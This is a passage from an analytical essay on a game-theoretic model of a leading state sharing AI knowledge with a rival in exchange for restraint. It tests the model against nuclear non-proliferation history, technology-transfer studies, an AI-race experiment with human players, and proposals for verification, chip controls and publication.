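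The leader does not profit from this either. At the start of a period, before it knows whether it will make a discovery, the safer race is worth 27.1 to it, down from 37.2 under the original bargain. The laggard's payoff stays at −2.4. The leader would gladly promise to keep sharing, but the laggard knows that the leader would break the promise after its next discovery.

This tests only the pact of one unit per discovery, and other pacts might survive. The leader would gain little by breaking this one, less than 1% of what the pact is worth to it. If the laggard paid 0.1 for each unit it received, a tenth of the cost of a period of research, both states would again prefer to keep the pact.

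## What nuclear history and later studies say about sharing technology with rivals

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) inspired the sharing bargain and is its closest real example. In the early 1960s President Kennedy warned Americans to expect a vast increase in the number of nuclear-armed states within a decade. Only nine states have the bomb today, although about forty could build one. Stafford and Trager credit the treaty with part of that difference and use its negotiation as a case study.

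### How civilian technology got into the treaty

By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that the treaty should forbid transferring nuclear weapons technology to states without it. Their talks had dealt only with stopping the spread of weapons. Many states without the bomb objected to a permanent division between five nuclear powers and everybody else. Glenn Seaborg, a former chair of the US Atomic Energy Commission, later recalled that these states "were not about to accept without resistance" a pact they thought so discriminatory.

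The superpowers particularly wanted signatures from several objectors that American intelligence had judged in 1958 to be capable of building a weapon within ten years. Washington and Moscow began revising the draft in the second half of 1967, and the UN General Assembly approved the final version in June 1968. Article IV contains the promise to share peaceful nuclear technology, and Article III requires that inspections not hamper a country's economic or technological development. The nuclear powers also accepted a clause on eventually giving up their own arsenals.

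Stafford and Trager see the Goldilocks effect in this history. The nuclear powers made concessions because several states could soon have built their own weapons. Most other states wanted help with nuclear energy and were not close enough to a bomb to prefer to keep pursuing one.

The history supports the model's account of the nuclear powers better than its account of other states. The Non-Proliferation Treaty offers the same terms to all states without nuclear weapons, including those that had no prospect of building any. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and all three built the bomb. They may have been too close to building it to accept the deal, as the model would suggest, but they also had enemies they feared. One negotiation isn't enough evidence to tell these explanations apart.

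In a 2014 article on the treaty's design, Dane Swango denies that it was a trade. He argues that the United States had not committed itself to helping states that renounced nuclear weapons, and that it was willing to share nuclear technology with some states outside the treaty. Stafford and Trager reply that the promise of help was essential to win over the states that had to give something up. They quote Swango's remark that non-aligned states and the superpowers' allies said they could not join unless they received something in exchange.

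Both accounts may be right, since Swango describes what the supplier intended and Stafford and Trager describe what the recipients demanded. But the difference matters for the model, because the sharing bargain is self-enforcing only if a laggard that breaks it loses the leader's help. If a state could stay outside the treaty and still receive American technology, the threat of losing that technology gave it little reason to join.

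That changed after India's nuclear explosion in 1974 showed how assistance could be misused. In *Supply to Deny* (2020), Rebecca Davis Gibbons found that most major suppliers then began to require recipients to join nonproliferation agreements, and that the prospect of civilian technology persuaded some states to join the NPT. This evidence suggests that the treaty was closer to the model's bargain in the years after 1974 than when it was adopted in 1968.

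### Whether civilian help spreads weapons

Several statistical studies suggest that nuclear assistance has helped weapons to spread. Matthew Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) draws on more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000, and found that states receiving such help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to build a bomb. *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), by Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow, linked the IAEA's technical cooperation to the pursuit of weapons. Stafford and Trager also cite Matthew Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* (2009), but Kroenig studied "sensitive" assistance, such as help with producing bomb-grade material, so his results are less directly relevant to ordinary help with reactors.

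These correlations are hard to interpret because a government that already wants a bomb has a good reason to ask for a reactor. Still, part of the effect could plausibly be real. In the model, too, a laggard that stopped wanting further units would be more dangerous than before the deal, because it would keep everything it had received.

Fuhrmann also found that states that signed the NPT were less likely to start a weapons programme. Together with Gibbons's results, this suggests that the conditions attached to assistance matter a great deal. Assistance may restrain a state that would lose it by seeking a bomb, but without conditions it only makes a bomb easier to build. However, the states most willing to sign were probably those least interested in weapons, which weakens this evidence.

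Assistance also has a benefit that does not depend on anyone's promise. Over the past three decades, the IAEA has increasingly advised states on preventing reactor accidents and protecting nuclear fuel from theft. The states that supply this advice also gain from it, because radiation and stolen fuel can cross borders.

### Where the treaty departs from the model

The bomb already existed when the negotiations began. Stafford and Trager treat this as a simplified version of their model in which the leader reaches TAI immediately, and say that the basic strategic problem is similar. The similarity is doubtful, because the leader in their Goldilocks case shares when it could lose the race to a laggard close behind, and by 1968 the United States could no longer lose the race to the first bomb. It feared a world with more nuclear states, which is closer to the model's other reason for sharing,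 the harm that a laggard's research does to everyone.

The laggards in the nuclear race also had more to gain by continuing than laggards in the model do. A state that builds the sixth or seventh nuclear arsenal can still deter an attack, whereas losing the race to TAI is final. The states that signed the NPT therefore gave up something valuable even though they had no chance of being first.

Stafford and Trager treat the treaty as a bargain between two groups, the five nuclear powers and the rest, but the number of states involved creates further difficulties. Suppliers can punish a state that cheats only if they all stop helping it, and each is tempted to keep a customer that the others have dropped. A state without weapons also has to consider its neighbours. It may be willing to stay out of the race only if they all do, however much help the nuclear powers offer.

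Finally, many of the states that gave up the bomb had a nuclear-armed ally to protect them. Stafford and Trager acknowledge that states with this protection will accept risks that major powers would not when forgoing a technology. This limits the lesson for AI more than anything else in the nuclear case. If the two leading AI powers are the United States and China, neither has a stronger ally that could protect it after dropping out of the race.

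### When a leader helps a rival for nothing

Leaders sometimes share technology without asking for restraint. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Jeffrey Ding's *Keep your enemies safer* (2024). In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Both countries wanted to avoid an accidental war, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons. A more complicated device, built deeper into the weapon, would be harder to explain safely.

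Stafford and Trager's model leaves out sharing of this kind, because the knowledge shared in it does not make the laggard's own research less dangerous. A leader therefore gains from sharing only if the laggard holds back in return. Permissive action links made an existing arsenal safer for both sides, so the United States had a reason to share them even with a rival that kept building weapons.

More often, the leader has to worry about what else its rival will do with the technology. *Geopolitical Frictions and Technology Transfers* (Camacho, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2025) models this with two countries. The leader first decides whether to offer its technology, and the laggard decides whether to accept it. Each country then divides its resources between weapons and consumer goods, and better technology makes it more productive at both. With some probability there is a conflict, and the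 countries divide all the consumer goods in proportion to their weapons. Otherwise, each country consumes what it has produced.

A technology transfer makes the laggard richer, so there is more to win in a conflict, but it also leads both countries to arm more heavily. The laggard always gains overall, but the leader may lose if the laggard starts far behind and peace is uncertain, because the laggard then puts much of its new capacity into weapons.

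The table applies these rules to a leader with resources of 100. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from Camacho and colleagues' paper.

| Laggard's resources at the start | Chance of peace | Leader's payoff without a transfer | If the laggard catches up fully (100) | If the laggard can only reach 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 82.8 | 75.0 | 68.8 |
| 10 | 50% | 68.1 | 75.0 | 68.8 |
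| 2 | 80% | 89.6 | 90.0 | 87.5 |

In the top row the laggard spends all it has on weapons, which is only 2, and the leader spends about 8. If the laggard caught up, each country would spend 25, so the leader blocks the transfer. The leader would agree if the laggard started at 10, because a rival at that level is already well armed and the extra wealth outweighs the extra weapons. It would also agree if peace were more likely, as long as the laggard could make full use of the technology. Camacho and colleagues call the outcome in the top row a "low-technology trap", since the laggard stays poor because its rival is afraid to help it.

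Stafford and Trager also expect a leader to withhold technology from a distant laggard when a unit of knowledge is valuable enough, but for almost the opposite reason. Their leader has no reason to offer the laggard a bargain because it is too weak to be a threat, whereas Camacho and colleagues' leader refuses because help would make a weak country strong. In Camacho and colleagues' arming model, the leader gains by sharing with close rivals, who always accept, while in Stafford and Trager's model a very close laggard may turn down the bargain.

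Patent records fit the claim about distant laggards. Camacho and colleagues measured technology transfer by cross-border patents from 1995 to 2018, and conflict by sanctions. During conflict, transfers from leaders to laggards were less frequent than transfers between other pairs of countries if the gap was larger or the laggard was less able to absorb new technology. This doesn't show which of the two reasons is correct, because both predict less sharing across a large gap. Patents are also a weak test of Stafford and Trager's bargain, since a company that patents an invention abroad is not offering it in return for restraint.

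Camacho and colleagues' game lasts one round, so the leader cannot make its help depend on how the laggard behaves later. The sharing bargain might offer a way out of the low-technology trap if the leader could demand that the laggard limit its arms, and could stop sharing when it saw the laggard build weapons. But the laggard would then have to accept being behind and poorly armed, with only the promise of more technology to protect it.

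### How people behave when they fall behind

If the sharing bargain collapses, the laggard starts the race from behind, so it matters whether people in that position take more risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, the July 2026 study mentioned earlier, 338 people played companies racing in pairs. Each race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average. The player who advanced furthest won 100 points, but each unsafe choice raised the winner's risk of losing everything, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

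Both hypotheses that the researchers registered in advance failed. Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The finding in the title comes from analyses that the researchers added later, and it is fragile. When both players had just made a safe choice, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. That result is barely significant (p = 0.048) and loses significance when the analysis leaves out the player's first-round choice (p = 0.113). Among players who had just made an unsafe choice while their opponent played safe, the estimated effect is in the opposite direction.

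The opponent's behaviour was a much better predictor. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, an opponent's unsafe choice multiplied the odds that a player would choose unsafely in the next round by about 1.8, at least when the players were level and the player had just chosen safely. This may be more worrying for the sharing bargain than the effect of falling behind, because if a breach leads one side to cut corners, the other may well copy it, whatever the gap between them. But the experiment differs greatly from a race between states. Only the player who took the risk could be harmed by it, and players could not drop out or share anything.

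### What rivals could share about AI

The NPT allows a state to run reactors but forbids it to build bombs, and inspectors check that it complies. The model doesn't separate permitted knowledge from forbidden knowledge in this way, since each unit the laggard receives brings it closer to TAI, and the bargain works only because the leader stays ahead. Stafford and Trager suggest that a real agreement could, like the NPT, let the laggard do research in related areas as long as it did not come too close to the forbidden technology. With general-purpose AI, it is hard to say how close is too close, because methods that make a system better at ordinary office work may also make it better at AI research.

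Bucknall and colleagues, who include Trager, looked for areas of safety research that rivals could share at lower risk. They considered whether cooperation would advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help a rival catch up, reveal other secrets, or give a rival a chance to do harm.

Evaluations, which test AI systems, can fail on several of these counts. Researchers develop techniques to draw out a system's best performance, and a rival can use the same techniques to improve its own systems. For example, adding "think step by step" to a prompt greatly improved performance on many tasks. Tests of a system's ability to carry out cyberattacks may also reveal sensitive information. Sharing computing infrastructure is risky too, because a rival could use the computers for another purpose or give itself hidden access.

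Bucknall and colleagues think rivals could cooperate more easily in two areas. They could write common protocols, for example on which AI accidents developers should report, because these mostly set down what everyone already knows. They could also develop ways to verify claims about AI, such as how much computing power a developer has used. They can design these methods to reveal only what both sides have agreed to show. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for example, countries may photograph each other's territory from the air, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. A rival helping to design a verification system might still build in a secret way to cheat. Developing the system in the open, with rewards for anyone who finds a flaw, would make this harder.

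However, these areas are poor candidates for what the leader offers in the sharing bargain. A laggard gives up its own research because it values the leader's discoveries, and a protocol that records common knowledge gives it little that is new. Knowledge that is safer to share is therefore less likely to persuade a rival to stay out of the race. Research on verification could still support the bargain by helping the leader check that the laggard has stopped.

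The model also treats knowledge as a single quantity, whereas AI developers need data, chips, software and engineers with practical experience, and a country can be ahead in one and behind in another. If the leader may choose which "unit" to share, it will choose something that is nearly useless without the rest. A rule to disclose everything up to a certain date would leave it less choice, but the laggard would still have to find out whether anything was missing, and much practical experience is never written down.

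Haydn Belfield (2025) has proposed an arrangement based on chips, which are easier to count. States could import advanced AI chips only if an international agency had certified their regulation of the most powerful AI systems. The threat of losing access would remain strong because a supplier can stop delivering chips and old ones wear out or become obsolete, whereas nobody can take back knowledge. But chips are useful for research as well as for running finished products, so the agency would have to know what each country was doing with them. Belfield's condition is also less demanding than Stafford and Trager's, because a country would have to regulate its AI developers but not necessarily give up the race.

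Sharing could also slow a race without keeping anyone out of it. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) modelled companies that each choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. In an illustrative case, three companies race through the most dangerous period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they all followed the common rule that was best for them as a group, they would take 69 months, with a 6% chance of catastrophe.

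Gan found that the companies would slow to this pace on their own if each published all its discoveries immediately. None could get ahead by working faster, and because everyone would use every discovery, each company's research would make its rivals' systems more dangerous as well as its own. Gan points out that real companies publish late and keep some research private, and that foreign rivals can read what they publish. Full publication would also remove a leader's main reason to accept Stafford and Trager's bargain, which is the certainty of reaching TAI first.
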